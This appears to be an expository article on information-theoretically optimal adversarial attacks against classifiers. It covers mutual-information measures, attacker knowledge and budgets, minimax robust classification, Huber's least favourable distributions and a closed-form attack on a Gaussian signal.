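# Information-theoretically optimal adversarial attacks and their use in robust machine learning

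## Adversarial attacks and how information is measured

An adversarial attack on a machine-learning system is a small, deliberate change to its input data, intended to make its output wrong. Most published attacks target one particular model. An information-theoretically optimal attack is the change, within a size limit, that leaves the least information in the data about the quantity of interest, regardless of which system then processes the data. Yi, Mudumbai and Xu (2020) posed the problem this way in *Derivation of Information-Theoretically Optimal Adversarial Attacks with Applications to Robust Machine Learning*. They wanted to know when small changes would harm even the best possible classifier.

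Throughout, U is the label a system tries to infer, such as the class of an image. X is the clean data, E is the perturbation an attacker adds, and Y = X + E is the attacked data the system receives. Lowercase letters (u, x, e, y) stand for particular values.

### Adversarial examples and the loss-maximising attack

The US standards institute NIST (2025) defines adversarial examples as samples whose classification an attacker can change to any chosen class, often with only a minimal perturbation. In the textbook case, a photograph looks the same to a person before and after the change, but the classifier assigns it to a different class. The idea predates deep learning, and NIST traces early instances to 1988 and to 2004 work on spam filters with linear classifiers. In 2013, two groups led by Christian Szegedy and Battista Biggio independently found that following the gradient of the attacker's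 objective was an effective general method.

An attacker with no limits could replace a picture of a cat with one of a dog, and the classifier would be correct to label it "dog". Every formal account therefore gives the attacker a perturbation budget. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) defines this budget as a set S of allowed perturbations around each data point. For images, the paper lets each pixel change by at most ε (an "ℓ∞ ball") as a rough approximation of perceptual similarity, and notes that better measures are still needed. Other definitions limit the average size of the perturbation over many inputs, so an attacker can change some inputs a lot and leave others unchanged.

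Given a trained model with parameters θ and a loss function L, which is large when the model does badly on an input, the usual attack solves

max over e in S of L(θ, x + e, u).

The fast gradient sign method does this in one step. It computes whether a small increase in each pixel would raise or lower the loss, then moves every pixel by the full ε in the direction that raises it. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps of the same kind and pulls the image back inside the budget after each one. A neural network's loss has many separate local peaks as the input varies, so neither method is guaranteed to find the highest one. Mądry and colleagues restarted projected gradient descent from 100,000 random points around the same image and found peaks that were far apart but very similar in height, with no extreme outliers. From this they conjectured that attacks using only gradients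 will not do much better, though they conceded that there could be some isolated, much higher peak that gradient methods fail to find.

A defender can put this attack inside the training procedure. Ordinary training picks θ to make the average loss small on clean data. Adversarial training picks θ to make the average loss small after the attacker has done his worst:

min over θ of 𝔼[ max over e in S of L(θ, X + e, U) ],

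where 𝔼 is the average over the data. The inner maximisation is the attack and the outer minimisation is the defence. In practice a training program perturbs each example against the current model, keeps the correct label, and updates the model on the result. NIST counts this among the most promising defences, at the price of extra computation and usually of some accuracy on clean data.

Everything in this min-max problem depends on the model, because the inner attack targets θ. If the attack succeeds, the cause may be θ or the data, and we need some information theory to tell which.

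### Entropy, mutual information and loss

Entropy measures uncertainty about U before anyone has looked at the data:

H(U) = −Σ p(u) log₂ p(u).

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithms are base 2. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that lands heads 90% of the time has 0.469 bits.

Now let someone toss a fair coin out of sight while a faulty sensor reports the result, wrongly in 10% of cases. This is a binary symmetric channel, which MacKay, in *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms*, introduces as a noisy disk drive that gets each bit wrong with probability f. Conditional entropy is the uncertainty about U that remains, on average, once Y is known:

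H(U|Y) = −Σ p(u, y) log₂ p(u|y).

After a report of "heads" the coin shows heads with probability 0.9, and after "tails" it shows tails with probability 0.9, so 0.469 bits of uncertainty remain either way. Mutual information is the reduction:

I(U;Y) = H(U) − H(U|Y).

For the coin, the mutual information is 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits. A sensor that is right nine times out of ten therefore conveys only a little over half of the information about the coin, because the reader cannot tell which reports are wrong. When Y is independent of U, the mutual information is zero.

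KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler) measures how far one probability distribution P is from another, Q:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(u) log₂ [P(u)/Q(u)].

The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are equal. The divergence of the 90/10 belief from the 50/50 belief is 0.531 bits. This matches the mutual information found earlier, because mutual information is the average divergence of the belief about U after seeing Y from the belief before.

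The last quantity is cross-entropy loss, which most classifiers are trained to minimize. A classifier takes y as input and assigns a probability q(u|y) to every possible label u. Its loss is −log₂ q(u|y) at the true label, averaged over the data. A classifier that assigns probability 0.9 to whatever the coin sensor reports has a loss of 0.469 bits. One that assigns 0.99 is overconfident and has a loss of 0.677 bits.

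Wang, Aeron and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Machine Learning via Privacy/Rate-Distortion Theory*, write out the identity behind these two figures. In the present notation it is

𝔼[−log₂ q(U|Y)] = H(U|Y) + KL(p(U|Y) ‖ q(U|Y)),

with the divergence averaged over Y. The first term on the right depends only on the data. The second depends on the classifier, and it vanishes when q matches the true probabilities of the labels given the data. The overconfident classifier's 0.677 bits are thus 0.469 bits that no one could have avoided plus 0.208 bits of its own making. It follows that H(U|Y) is the lowest average loss any classifier can reach on Y.

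A defender might hope to get around this floor by cleaning the data first, say with a denoising filter or a second network. The data-processing inequality rules that out. If a system computes some Z from Y and has no other access to U, then

I(U;Z) ≤ I(U;Y).

If the coin sensor's report passes through a second, equally faulty channel, the combined error rate is 18%, and the information drops from 0.531 to 0.320 bits. The inequality holds for any processing, random or deterministic. A filter may well help a mediocre classifier use information that Y still contains, which shrinks the second term of the identity, but it cannot restore information that the attack removed. A second sensor that observes the coin independently could restore it, but the inequality doesn't cover new data.

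### The information-minimising attack

The attack that Yi and colleagues define goes straight for the unavoidable term:

min over p(E|U,X) in 𝒫 of I(U; X + E).

The attacker chooses p(E|U,X), the probability distribution of the perturbation given the label and the clean data. The set 𝒫 contains the distributions that respect the budget. The paper's main example is 𝔼‖E‖² ≤ D, which caps the average squared length of the perturbation (the paper's text describes this as the average norm, but the formula has the square). Since H(U) is fixed, minimizing I(U;Y) is the same as maximizing H(U|Y), so this attack raises the lower bound on every classifier's loss.

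The coin example shows how much the two kinds of attack can differ. If an attacker inverts every report, the loss of the well-calibrated classifier that puts 0.9 on the sensor's report rises from 0.469 to about 3 bits. The information in the data is unchanged, because a classifier that swapped "heads" and "tails" would bring the loss back to 0.469. Now suppose the attacker can alter only one report in ten, but sees both the coin and the report. He removes the most information by altering only correct reports. The error rate then rises to 20%, the information falls to 0.278 bits, and no classifier can get its average loss below 0.722 bits.

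The definition leaves out the model so that it can measure the vulnerability of the decision problem itself. Yi and colleagues observe that earlier work tends to explain adversarial examples by some deficiency in practical systems, which implies that a better design would remove them. They look instead for decision problems whose statistics make even the theoretically optimal system vulnerable. NIST describes a field in which researchers publish defences and stronger attacks then break them, including one study that got past 13 defences. A defence that fails may have been poorly designed or may have attempted something impossible, and the failure alone can't show which. If the minimum of I(U;Y) is close to zero, the task was impossible and no design will help. If it is high, a good classifier exists in principle, but the definition doesn't show how to find or train it.

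Attacks that remove information limit the best achievable performance, but they need not make every system perform worse. A classifier that ignores the sensor and always answers 50/50 has a loss of 1 bit both before and after the attack. Yi and colleagues therefore overstate their result when they call such attacks inherently transferable on the ground that lost information degrades the performance of "any conceivable decision system." Their definition also doesn't explain the transfer observed in practice, where an attacker builds a perturbation against a substitute model and it also fools the real target. NIST reports that researchers are still working out why this happens, and that one possible reason is that different models learn similar decision boundaries. Attacks of that sort could transfer without removing much information from the data.

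The optimal attack is also a poor model of real attackers. NIST recounts a study of a commercial phishing detector that found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 web pages the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without optimising anything. The information-minimising attack is a worst case, useful for marking the limit of what a defender could hope for.

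The authors presented parts of the work at Iowa State University in November 2019 and at a University of Iowa workshop in July 2020, the month of the preprint. A five-page version with the same title and the same central claims in its abstract, Yi, Mudumbai and Xu (2024), appeared in the record of the Asilomar Conference on Signals, Systems, and Computers in October 2024. Privacy researchers had already arrived at the same minimisation independently of adversarial examples. As Wang and colleagues recount, these researchers wanted to release useful data X in a slightly distorted form Y that reveals as little as possible about a sensitive quantity U. The "attacker" in that setting is the person protecting the secret. Wang and colleagues also prove that the attack based on this minimisation and the ideal robust classifier are the two sides of a single game.

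### The kinship with rate-distortion theory

Both groups connect the problem to rate-distortion theory, the branch of information theory that deals with lossy compression. Someone who compresses a photograph wants to store as few bits as possible and will accept a copy that differs somewhat from the original. If U is the original, Y the copy and d(U,Y) the distortion between them, the smallest number of bits needed per item is

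R(D) = min of I(U;Y) over all p(y|u) with 𝔼[d(U,Y)] ≤ D.

For a long run of fair coin tosses, with a copy that may get up to 10% of them wrong, R is 0.531 bits per toss, so a thousand tosses fit into roughly 531 bits. This is the same number as for the coin sensor, because the best compressor produces a copy that relates to the original just as the faulty sensor's reports relate to the coin. An efficient compressor discards as much information as the permitted distortion allows, so that it has less to store. An attacker also wants to discard information, but does so to harm the reader.

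The compressor works on U itself, whereas the attacker can't change the label U, such as whether a photograph shows a cat or a dog. He can change only the pixels X, which depend partly on the label but also on unrelated things such as the background and the lighting. His budget therefore limits the distance between X and Y, while his success depends on the information between U and Y. Wang and colleagues note that the attack problem becomes exactly the rate-distortion problem when the data and the label are the same (X = U). They add that the answers to the two problems differ in meaning, because rate-distortion theory concerns the efficient coding of long runs of data, whereas the privacy problem, and therefore the attack, concerns a single instance, which may have very many dimensions with any statistical structure among them.

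## Stating the attack problem: knowledge, budget and measure of damage

The information-minimising attack solves min I(U; X + E) over p(E|U,X) in 𝒫. The best attack depends on three choices in this formula. Conditioning on U and X gives the attacker full knowledge of the label and the data, 𝒫 limits how far the attacker can move the data, and I(U; X + E) is one of several ways to measure the damage.

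### What the attacker sees

An informed attacker sees the label U and the clean data X, and draws the perturbation E from p(E|U,X). A data-only attacker sees only X and draws E from p(E|X), whatever the label. A blind attacker sees neither and draws E from a fixed p(E). An attacker can ignore what they know, so the informed attacker can remove at least as much information as the data-only attacker, who can remove at least as much as the blind one.

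Yi and colleagues assume an informed attacker. This is the cautious choice for a defender, because any limit on the damage an informed attacker can do also holds for attackers who know less. It is also often realistic, since a spammer knows that his message is spam, and someone who puts stickers on a road sign knows which sign it is. The loss-maximising attack is informed too, because it uses the true label to compute the loss. The data-only attacker fits cases where nobody knows the label yet, such as a medical scan before diagnosis, while the blind attacker resembles a radio jammer. If the clean data determine the label, as a clear photograph does, an attacker who sees X also knows U, so the data-only and informed attackers are equivalent.

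A blind attacker has to be random, because if he adds the same e to every input, a reader who knows this can subtract e and recover the input exactly. A data-only attacker can do damage without randomness by moving two different inputs to the same place. He can't accidentally give the reader more information about U, because U influences Y only through X, and the data-processing inequality then gives I(U;Y) ≤ I(U;X). An informed attacker can, for example by shifting every cat picture one way and every dog picture another. This may fool an existing classifier, but a new one trained on the shifted pictures can learn the label from the shift.

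All three attackers also know the joint distribution p(U,X) exactly, which no real attacker does for anything as complex as photographs.

In the coin example, a blind attacker alters one report in ten at random and raises the error rate from 10% to 18%. Seeing the report doesn't help him, because heads and tails are symmetric. If he also sees the coin, he can raise the error rate to the 20% found earlier. The gap is wider for some Gaussian signals, as the next section shows.

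### Average and per-input budgets

Wang and colleagues consider two kinds of budget for a distance d between clean data X and attacked data Y. The average budget requires 𝔼[d(X,Y)] ≤ ε, while the per-input budget requires d(X,Y) ≤ ε with probability 1. An attack that stays within the limit on every input also stays within it on average, so the average budget gives the attacker at least as much power for the same ε.

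An average budget can let the attacker do much more damage than a per-point limit of the same size. Suppose the data take the values 0, 2 and 4 with equal probability, and each value is its own class, so the label has log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits of entropy. If no point can move by more than 1, the attacker can leave at most 0.918 bits of uncertainty about the label (derived below). If points can move by 1 on average, the attacker can move each outer point to the middle one with probability 3/4, which leaves 1.31 bits of uncertainty. With an average budget of 4/3, the attacker can move every point to 2 and remove all information about the label.

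The per-input budget is closer to what people mean by a small perturbation of an image. An average-budget attacker may replace a few images completely, which a viewer would notice. The average budget suits physical signals, where a transmitter has limited average power, and it often leads to simpler formulas. A defender who tolerates every average-budget attack also tolerates every per-input attack of the same size, but a pessimistic result under an average budget may not hold for per-input attacks.

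Both budgets can be restated as limits on whole distributions. Suppose the data of one class are a pile of sand that an attack reshapes. Among all the ways to move the sand from the old pile to the new one, the 1-Wasserstein distance is the smallest possible average distance moved, and the ∞-Wasserstein distance is the smallest possible maximum. Pydi and Jog (2022) explain in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* that a per-input attack on a class therefore amounts to choosing a new distribution within ∞-Wasserstein distance ε of the clean one. Wang and colleagues describe the average budget with the 1-Wasserstein distance, and treat a label change as an infinite distance so that the attacker can change only the inputs.

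### Mutual information, error rate and KL divergence

Besides needing no model, mutual information applies to any number of classes and to continuous quantities.

Most users care more about how often a classifier is wrong. If there are two equally likely classes, and their attacked data follow the distributions P₀ and P₁, the lowest possible error rate is

½ [1 − TV(P₀, P₁)].

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that P₀ and P₁ assign to the same event. For a per-input budget, the attacker can raise this error rate to

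½ [1 − D_ε(P₀, P₁)],

where P₀ and P₁ are now the clean distributions. Here D_ε is the share of each class that nobody can pair off with data of the other class lying within 2ε. Two points that close together can both move to the midpoint, where no classifier can separate them. For example, let all of class 0 lie at 0, half of class 1 at 1.5 and the other half at 5, with ε = 1. Half of the data can be paired, so the attacker can force an error rate of 25%. Pydi and Jog extend this formula, which earlier authors had proved for equally frequent classes, to classes of unequal frequency.

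The error rate depends only on the probability of the most likely label. If a classifier gives one label a probability of 60%, its error rate is 40% whether the remaining probability is on one other label or spread over a hundred, but the mutual information differs between these cases.

KL divergence matters when the reader has many independent observations of the same label. *Minimax Robust Detection* (Fauß, Zoubir and Poor, 2021), a survey of robust statistical testing, uses the Chernoff–Stein lemma to describe this case. A test between two classes can make two kinds of error. If the reader holds the probability of one kind fixed, the probability of the other falls roughly as 2^(−N·KL) after N observations. For the coin sensor, an informed attacker lowers the KL divergence from 2.54 to 1.20 bits, so the reader needs about 17 reports instead of 8 to reduce the second probability to one in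 a million.

| Attack on the coin sensor | Mutual information (bits) | Lowest error rate | KL divergence between reports for heads and tails (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.531 | 10% | 2.54 |
| Blind or data-only | 0.320 | 18% | 1.40 |
| Informed | 0.278 | 20% | 1.20 |

For single inputs, an attack can do serious damage without changing the KL divergence. The divergence is infinite whenever one class can produce data that the other never could, even if this happens once in a million cases, and it can stay infinite after the attack. Fauß and colleagues also warn against choosing a KL budget merely because KL appears in the error formula. They think the budget should be based on an assessment of what can go wrong with the data.

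All three measures compare the classifier's output with the original label. Some authors instead count a perturbed point as an error only if the classifier's output differs from the true class at the new location. A perfect classifier has no adversarial risk under that definition, but it does under the one used here unless the classes lie at least 2ε apart.

### Why the problem is convex

For a fixed p(U), mutual information is a convex function of p(y|u), the distribution of the attacked data for each label. The attack enters this distribution linearly:

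p(y|u) = Σₓ p(x|u) p(E = y − x | u, x).

I(U;Y) is convex in the attack because a convex function of a linear function is convex. Yi and colleagues state this as a lemma for any convex set of allowed attacks. Both kinds of budget give a convex set, because a random choice between two attacks that respect the budget also respects it.

The coin toss also explains the convexity. A reader who learned the result of each toss would receive the average of the information under the two attacks. Without the result, the reader can't receive more, so mixing two attacks leaves no more information than that average, and often less.

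If the attack problem is convex, an attack that no small change can improve is the best attack overall, which is not guaranteed for attacks on a neural network's loss. A convex problem can still be far too large to solve, because the attacker has to choose a probability for every combination of label, image and perturbation, and there are more possible images, even small ones, than any computer can list.

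Convexity also requires allowing random attacks, because a coin-toss mixture of two deterministic attacks is not deterministic. An attacker who may not randomise therefore faces a harder problem and may get a worse result.

### The attack as one side of a game

Adversarial training puts the classifier first. It commits to its parameters, and the attacker responds. In the information-minimising attack the order is reversed, because the attacker commits to a distribution and the ideal classifier adapts to the attacked data. Moving second is never a disadvantage, so the classifier's loss when it moves first is at least as high as when it moves second. Wang and colleagues prove that for ideal classifiers the two are equal:

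min over q of max over p in 𝒟 of 𝔼[−log₂ q(U|Y)]
= max over p in 𝒟 of min over q of 𝔼[−log₂ q(U|Y)]
= max over p in 𝒟 of H(U|Y).

Here q ranges over all classifiers, and 𝒟 is the set of joint distributions of label and attacked data the attacker can produce. The first line is the lowest worst-case loss any classifier can guarantee. The last line is the greatest uncertainty the attacker can cause, which the information-minimising attack achieves.

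The second equality follows from the cross-entropy identity in the previous section. Let h* be the greatest uncertainty. To prove the first equality, Wang and colleagues need to find one classifier whose loss is at most h* against every attack in 𝒟.

For each attack, consider the collection of classifiers with a loss of at most h* against it. This collection always contains the classifier matched to that attack. Suppose the collections for two attacks, p₁ and p₂, had no classifier in common. Because the loss is linear in the attack and convex in the classifier, some mixture of p₁ and p₂ would then give every classifier a loss above h*. But 𝒟 is convex, so this mixture is an allowed attack, and the classifier matched to it has a loss of at most h*. This contradiction shows that the two collections must overlap. Repeating the argument shows that the collections for any finite number of attacks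 share a classifier, and a compactness argument extends this to all attacks. Any classifier that belongs to every collection is an ideal robust classifier.

The theorem assumes finite sets of labels and data values, and a closed, convex 𝒟. For continuous data, Wang and colleagues enlarge the set of classifiers to what statisticians call generalised decision rules, and replace the minimum and maximum with an infimum and supremum. The game's minimax and maximin values are still equal, but there may be no single best attack, only a sequence of attacks that approach the limit.

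Farnia and Tse's earlier minimax theorem required the best classifier to change continuously with the attack. Wang and colleagues show why this condition fails for adversarial perturbations. Suppose one attack moves a tiny amount of class 0 data to an otherwise empty location, and another moves a tiny amount of class 1 data there. As the amounts shrink to zero, the two attacks become identical, but the best classifiers still give opposite answers at that location.

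The equality holds when the minimum is taken over all classifiers. A real neural network can represent only some of them, so its lowest worst-case loss may be well above h*. Making the network robust also worsens its performance on clean data, by an amount given in a later section.

### Three points on a line

Wang and colleagues illustrate the value of randomness with the points 0, 2 and 4 from above, where each point is its own class and can move by at most 1. The outer points should move inward, to 1 and 3. That leaves the middle point, which the attacker sends to 1 with probability α and to 3 otherwise.

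With α = 0.5, one third of the data arriving at 1 come from the middle point and two thirds from the outer one, and the same is true at 3. The remaining uncertainty is the entropy of a one-third/two-thirds split, 0.918 bits. A deterministic attacker must set α to 0 or 1. If the attacker always sends the middle point to 1, all data at 3 come from 4. Only the data at 1, two thirds of the total, have an uncertain origin. They are equally likely to have come from the middle point or the outer one, so the average uncertainty is 0.667 bits.

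If the classifier moves first, it gives probability 2/3 to the nearby outer class and 1/3 to the middle class at 1 and 3. At 0, 2 and 4 it can be certain, because only one class can end up there. Its loss is at most 0.585 bits on each outer class and 1.585 bits on the middle class, so its average loss is at most 0.918 bits. The attacker reaches this average by moving the outer points inward and sending the middle point always to 1, always to 3, or to either at random. Randomizing doesn't help the attacker, because the classifier can no longer exploit a pattern.

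The same reasoning holds for any fixed classifier under a per-input budget. The expected loss of a random attack is an average over its possible moves, so the best single move for each input does at least as well. Pydi and Jog prove that random and deterministic attacks are equivalent for general losses under a mild continuity condition. An average budget allows a small exception, because the attacker may have only enough budget left to move the last input some of the time.

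An attacker who faces a finished product moves second and can be predictable. Randomness matters if the defender can study the attack and retrain.

The example also shows that the worst attack doesn't fully determine the best classifier. The optimal attack never leaves any data at 2, so its statistics don't show what the classifier should answer there. A classifier could match those statistics everywhere else and answer "class 4" with certainty at 2, but its loss would be infinite if the attacker left the middle point where it was.

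### Hiding a sensitive variable

When the attacker moves first, the game is the privacy problem mentioned earlier. For example, a hospital publishes slightly distorted patient records to hide a diagnosis U, and a snooper then chooses the classifier q that best infers U from them. Wang and colleagues credit Calmon and Fawaz (2012) with formulating this problem as a game. They add a theorem showing that the result would be the same if the snooper had to commit to a classifier before seeing how the hospital distorts its records.

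A hospital that holds the diagnoses can use them to choose the distortion, as an informed attacker would, while one that holds only the records is like a data-only attacker.

*Privacy Aware Learning* (Duchi, Jordan and Wainwright, 2013) studies a related problem in which people disguise their data before a learning algorithm receives them. The secret is the data point X, and the algorithm needs only the overall pattern across many people. Duchi and colleagues note that ordinary mutual information has deficiencies as a privacy measure, and they require I(X;Y), where Y is the disguised version of X, to be small for every distribution of X.

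Mutual information is an average, so it can hide serious harm to individuals. A release that fully discloses one record in a thousand and reveals nothing about the rest has low mutual information. H(U|Y) is also an average, so when it is used to measure an attack, the same value may reflect slight uncertainty about every input or complete uncertainty about a few.

### From remaining uncertainty to an error rate

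Fano's inequality converts H(U|Y) into a minimum error rate. If there are M possible labels, and a classifier guesses wrongly with probability Pₑ, then

H(U|Y) ≤ h(Pₑ) + Pₑ log₂(M − 1),

where h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p. To see why, imagine telling someone who has only the classifier's guess what the true label is. Saying whether the guess is right takes at most h(Pₑ) bits on average. If it is wrong, picking out the true label from the other M − 1 takes at most log₂(M − 1) more.

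When an informed attacker targets the coin sensor, H(U|Y) is 0.722 bits. With two labels the last term vanishes, and the inequality gives an error rate of at least 20%, which matches the actual rate. With ten classes, one bit of remaining uncertainty means an error rate of at least about 13.5%.

The bound can be loose. In the three-point example, 0.918 bits and three labels give a minimum error rate of 19.9%, while the true minimum is 33.3%. The inequality allows for two wrong labels, but at 1 and at 3 there is only one. The best classifier's error rate also never exceeds half of H(U|Y), so the two bounds place it between 19.9% and 45.9% in this example.

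### Whether the measures agree on the best attack

In the three-point example, the lowest error rate is 33.3% for every α, because the outer class is always at least as likely as the middle class at 1 and at 3. All these attacks are therefore equally good by error rate, but they leave between 0.667 and 0.918 bits of uncertainty. The attack with α = 0.5 is optimal by both measures. Whether such a common optimum exists in general is an old question in robust statistics.

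Peter Huber studied a version of the attack problem in 1965. A statistician has to decide which of two known distributions produced some data, but a share δ of the observations may come from an arbitrary distribution H, so the data follow (1 − δ)P + δH, where P is one of the known distributions. Huber found the pair of contaminated distributions that is hardest for the best possible test to tell apart, now known as the least favourable distributions. The best test against them uses the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of an observation under one distribution divided by its probability under the other, but clips it at both ends so that no single outlier can decide the result.

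*Old Bands, New Tracks* (2015), a paper on robust testing, sets out two ways to recognise such a pair. Huber's original criterion concerns error probabilities, which the pair should make as large as possible. Huber and Strassen later found a criterion based on similarity, under which the pair minimises a whole family of distances called f-divergences at once. An f-divergence has the form

D_f(P₁‖P₀) = Σ f(p₁/p₀) p₀,

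where f is convex and f(1) = 0. KL divergence belongs to this family. So does mutual information, if there are two classes with fixed frequencies.

The two criteria are equivalent because, as Fauß and colleagues explain, every f-divergence with a twice-differentiable f is a weighted sum of total variation distances, one for each ratio of class frequencies. A pair of distributions that is hardest to tell apart at every ratio therefore also minimizes all these divergences.

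Huber and Strassen also found in 1973 when such a pair exists. Let v(A) be the highest probability that the attacker can give to an event A. The key condition is that v is "2-alternating":

v(A ∪ B) + v(A ∩ B) ≤ v(A) + v(B).

Contamination satisfies this inequality, and Pydi and Jog prove that perturbations with a per-input norm limit do too. The attacker can move a data point into A if the point starts within ε of A, so v(A) is the probability, under the clean distribution, of the set A enlarged by a margin of ε. Enlarging a union gives the union of the enlarged sets, while enlarging an intersection gives a set contained in the intersection of the enlarged sets, and the inequality follows. The harder part of their work is showing that these probabilities are well defined, since enlarging a set can produce one whose probability is undefined in the standard theory.

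From this they derive a minimax theorem for the error rate. With two classes and data in ordinary Euclidean space, there is a worst pair of attacked distributions and a single best classifier, and neither side gains by moving second. Combined with Huber and Strassen's result, this seems to imply that one attack is optimal for the error rate, mutual information and KL divergence at the same time. The inference applies only to an informed attacker, who can perturb each class separately, because a data-only attacker has to treat overlapping classes alike. Knowing that a common optimum exists also doesn't tell us how to find it, and according to *Robust Hypothesis Testing with Wasserstein Uncertainty Sets* (2021), least favourable distributions are difficult to obtain in general.

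Under an average budget, the attack that causes the highest error rate may not leave the most uncertainty about the class, even with two classes. Suppose class A lies at 0 and 10 and class B at 1 and 12, with a quarter of the data at each point, and the average move can be at most 0.25. The attacker maximizes the error rate by using the whole budget on the close pair, swapping the points at 0 and 1 half of the time. This makes them indistinguishable and gives an error rate of 25%, with 0.5 bits of uncertainty. If the attacker instead swaps the close pair 30% of the time and the distant pair (10 and 12) 10% of the time, the error rate is only 20%, but the uncertainty rises to 0.675 bits because every point is now somewhat ambiguous.

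With more than two classes, it can be impossible for one attack to maximise both the error rate and the uncertainty about the true class, even with a per-input budget. Suppose three inner points lie at distance 1 from a centre, in directions 120° apart, and three outer points lie at distance 3 in the same directions. All six are equally likely, each is its own class, and no point can move by more than 1. To cause the most errors, the attacker moves each inner point and its outer neighbour to the midpoint between them. This produces three evenly split pairs, with a 50% error rate and 1 bit of uncertainty. To leave the most uncertainty, the attacker still moves the outer points to the midpoints, but sends each inner point to the centre half of the time, where the three inner classes become indistinguishable. This raises the uncertainty to 1.085 bits but lowers the error rate to 41.7%.

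Fauß and colleagues report the same difficulty for contamination. They minimise a weighted sum of two KL divergences for three bell curves with 25% outliers, and find that the worst-case distributions depend on the weights. They conclude that, for more than two classes, no distributions are least favourable in Huber's strong sense under any useful model of uncertainty. An attack on a ten-class image dataset can therefore be optimal for mutual information but not for the error rate.

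## The optimal attack on a single Gaussian signal

The attack problem has an exact solution when the data consist of one noisy measurement. The label U is then a continuous quantity, such as a voltage, rather than a class. Suppose it follows a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with mean zero and variance a². A sensor records X = U + W, where W is Gaussian noise with variance s², independent of U. The attacker adds E with 𝔼[E²] ≤ D, so the reader receives Y = U + W + E. Before the attack, the data contain

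I(U;X) = ½ log₂(1 + a²/s²)

bits about U. Yi and colleagues solve this case for an informed attacker, who can subtract U from X and therefore also knows the noise W exactly.

### Why the best perturbation is Gaussian

Yi and colleagues prove that the best E is jointly Gaussian with U and W, which means that it is a weighted sum of U, W and independent Gaussian noise. The attacker may make E depend on U and W in any way, but he gains nothing from a more complicated rule, such as adding a large push only when U is positive.

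To prove this, take any attack that respects the budget. Its mean may as well be zero, since the reader could subtract a constant shift. Let r = 𝔼[UE] and t = 𝔼[WE] be the covariances of the perturbation with the signal and with the noise. If the attacker uses the whole budget, the variance of the attacked data is

Var(Y) = a² + s² + D + 2r + 2t.

The best linear estimate of U from Y is kY, with k = (a² + r)/Var(Y). Call its error Z = U − kY. Writing h for differential entropy, the counterpart of entropy for continuous quantities, we get

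I(U;Y) = h(U) − h(U|Y)
= h(U) − h(Z|Y)
≥ h(U) − h(Z)
≥ h(U) − ½ log₂(2πe Var(Z)).

The second line holds because anyone who knows Y also knows kY, and subtracting a known number from U leaves the uncertainty as it was. The third holds because knowing Y can't increase the average uncertainty about Z. The last uses the fact that a Gaussian has the highest entropy of all distributions with the same variance. Putting in the variances gives

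I(U;Y) ≥ −½ log₂(1 − ρ²), with ρ² = (a² + r)² / (a² Var(Y)),

where ρ is the correlation between U and Y.

If E is jointly Gaussian with U and W, both inequalities become equalities. Z and Y are then jointly Gaussian, so because they are uncorrelated, they are also independent. So for every attack there is a Gaussian attack with the same covariances that leaves no more information than the original attack.

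This reduces the choice of a whole probability distribution to a choice of two numbers. They have to satisfy

r²/a² + t²/s² ≤ D,

because the left side is the power of the part of E that a linear formula can predict from U and W, and a part can't have more power than the whole. Yi and colleagues stop at this point and leave the minimisation over r and t to a computer, but it also has a closed form.

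### The closed form

Split the perturbation into three parts:

E = −(c/a)U + (n/s)W + F.

The attacker uses c² of the budget to cancel the signal and n² to amplify the existing noise. Adding fresh independent noise F would waste budget, because amplifying the existing noise raises the noise power from s² to (s + n)², while fresh noise of power n² raises it only to s² + n². The best attack therefore adds no randomness of its own, so F = 0 and c² + n² = D.

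After the attack the signal has amplitude a − c and the noise has amplitude s + n. The attacker minimises their ratio

m = (a − c)/(s + n),

and the information left is ½ log₂(1 + m²).

This has a simple picture. Plot noise amplitude horizontally and signal amplitude vertically, so that the clean data lie at the point (s, a). The attacker can move this point by a distance of up to √D, and m is the slope of the line from the origin to where it ends up. He wants the flattest line that still touches the circle of radius √D around (s, a), which is a tangent. The distance from (s, a) to a line of slope m through the origin is (a − ms)/√(1 + m²). Setting this equal to √D and squaring gives

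(s² − D)m² − 2asm + a² − D = 0.

For D below a² and different from s², the smallest positive solution is

m = [a·s − √(D(a² + s² − D))] / (s² − D).

At D = s² the fraction becomes 0/0. Multiplying top and bottom by a·s + √(D(a² + s² − D)) gives an equivalent form without this problem:

m = (a² − D) / [a·s + √(D(a² + s² − D))].

At D = s² this equals (a² − s²)/(2as). It falls to zero at D = a², where the attacker can choose E = −U and the reader receives only noise. A larger D doesn't help the attacker further, and using it carelessly would help the reader. For instance, if E = −2U, the reader receives −U + W and can undo the attack by flipping the sign.

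A tangent meets the radius at a right angle, which here means that E is uncorrelated with Y. Since both are Gaussian, they are also independent, so the reader can't use the attacked data to estimate the perturbation and subtract some of it. By Pythagoras' theorem, the right angle also gives Var(Y) = a² + s² − D, so the attacked data vary less than the clean data.

Take a² = s² = 1 and D = 0.25. The clean data contain 0.500 bits about U. The formula gives m = 0.451, which leaves 0.134 bits after the attack. The attacker uses 0.208 of the total budget of 0.25 to cancel the signal and the remaining 0.042 to amplify the noise. The best estimate of U from the clean data has a mean squared error of 0.50. Under attack, the lowest possible error rises to 0.83, not far from the error of 1 that comes from always guessing zero.

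These figures are for a reader who knows the attack and adapts to it. A reader who keeps using the best estimate for clean data, ½Y, has an error of 0.893 under the same attack. The loss-maximising attack on that reader splits the budget equally between signal and noise and raises the error slightly further, to 0.916. But if the reader then adapts, the error falls to 0.814, below the 0.831 that the information-minimising attack guarantees.

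### How much the attacker's knowledge matters

A blind attacker's E can't depend on U or W, so r and t are zero. The lower bound from the proof then becomes ½ log₂(1 + a²/(s² + D)), and plain Gaussian noise achieves it. In the example, this leaves 0.424 bits of information.

The data-only attacker sees the sum U + W but not its parts. Since E then depends on U only through X, the squared correlation between U and Y is a product of two factors, the squared correlation between U and X and that between X and Y. The first is a²/(a² + s²), whatever the attacker does. To bound the second, treat Y as an estimate of X. Its mean squared error is at most D, and the best linear estimate of X from Y must do at least as well, so

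(a² + s²)(1 − ρ²(X,Y)) ≤ D.

The squared correlation between X and Y is therefore at least 1 − D/(a² + s²), and the least information the attacker can leave is

−½ log₂(1 − [a²/(a² + s²)] [1 − D/(a² + s²)]).

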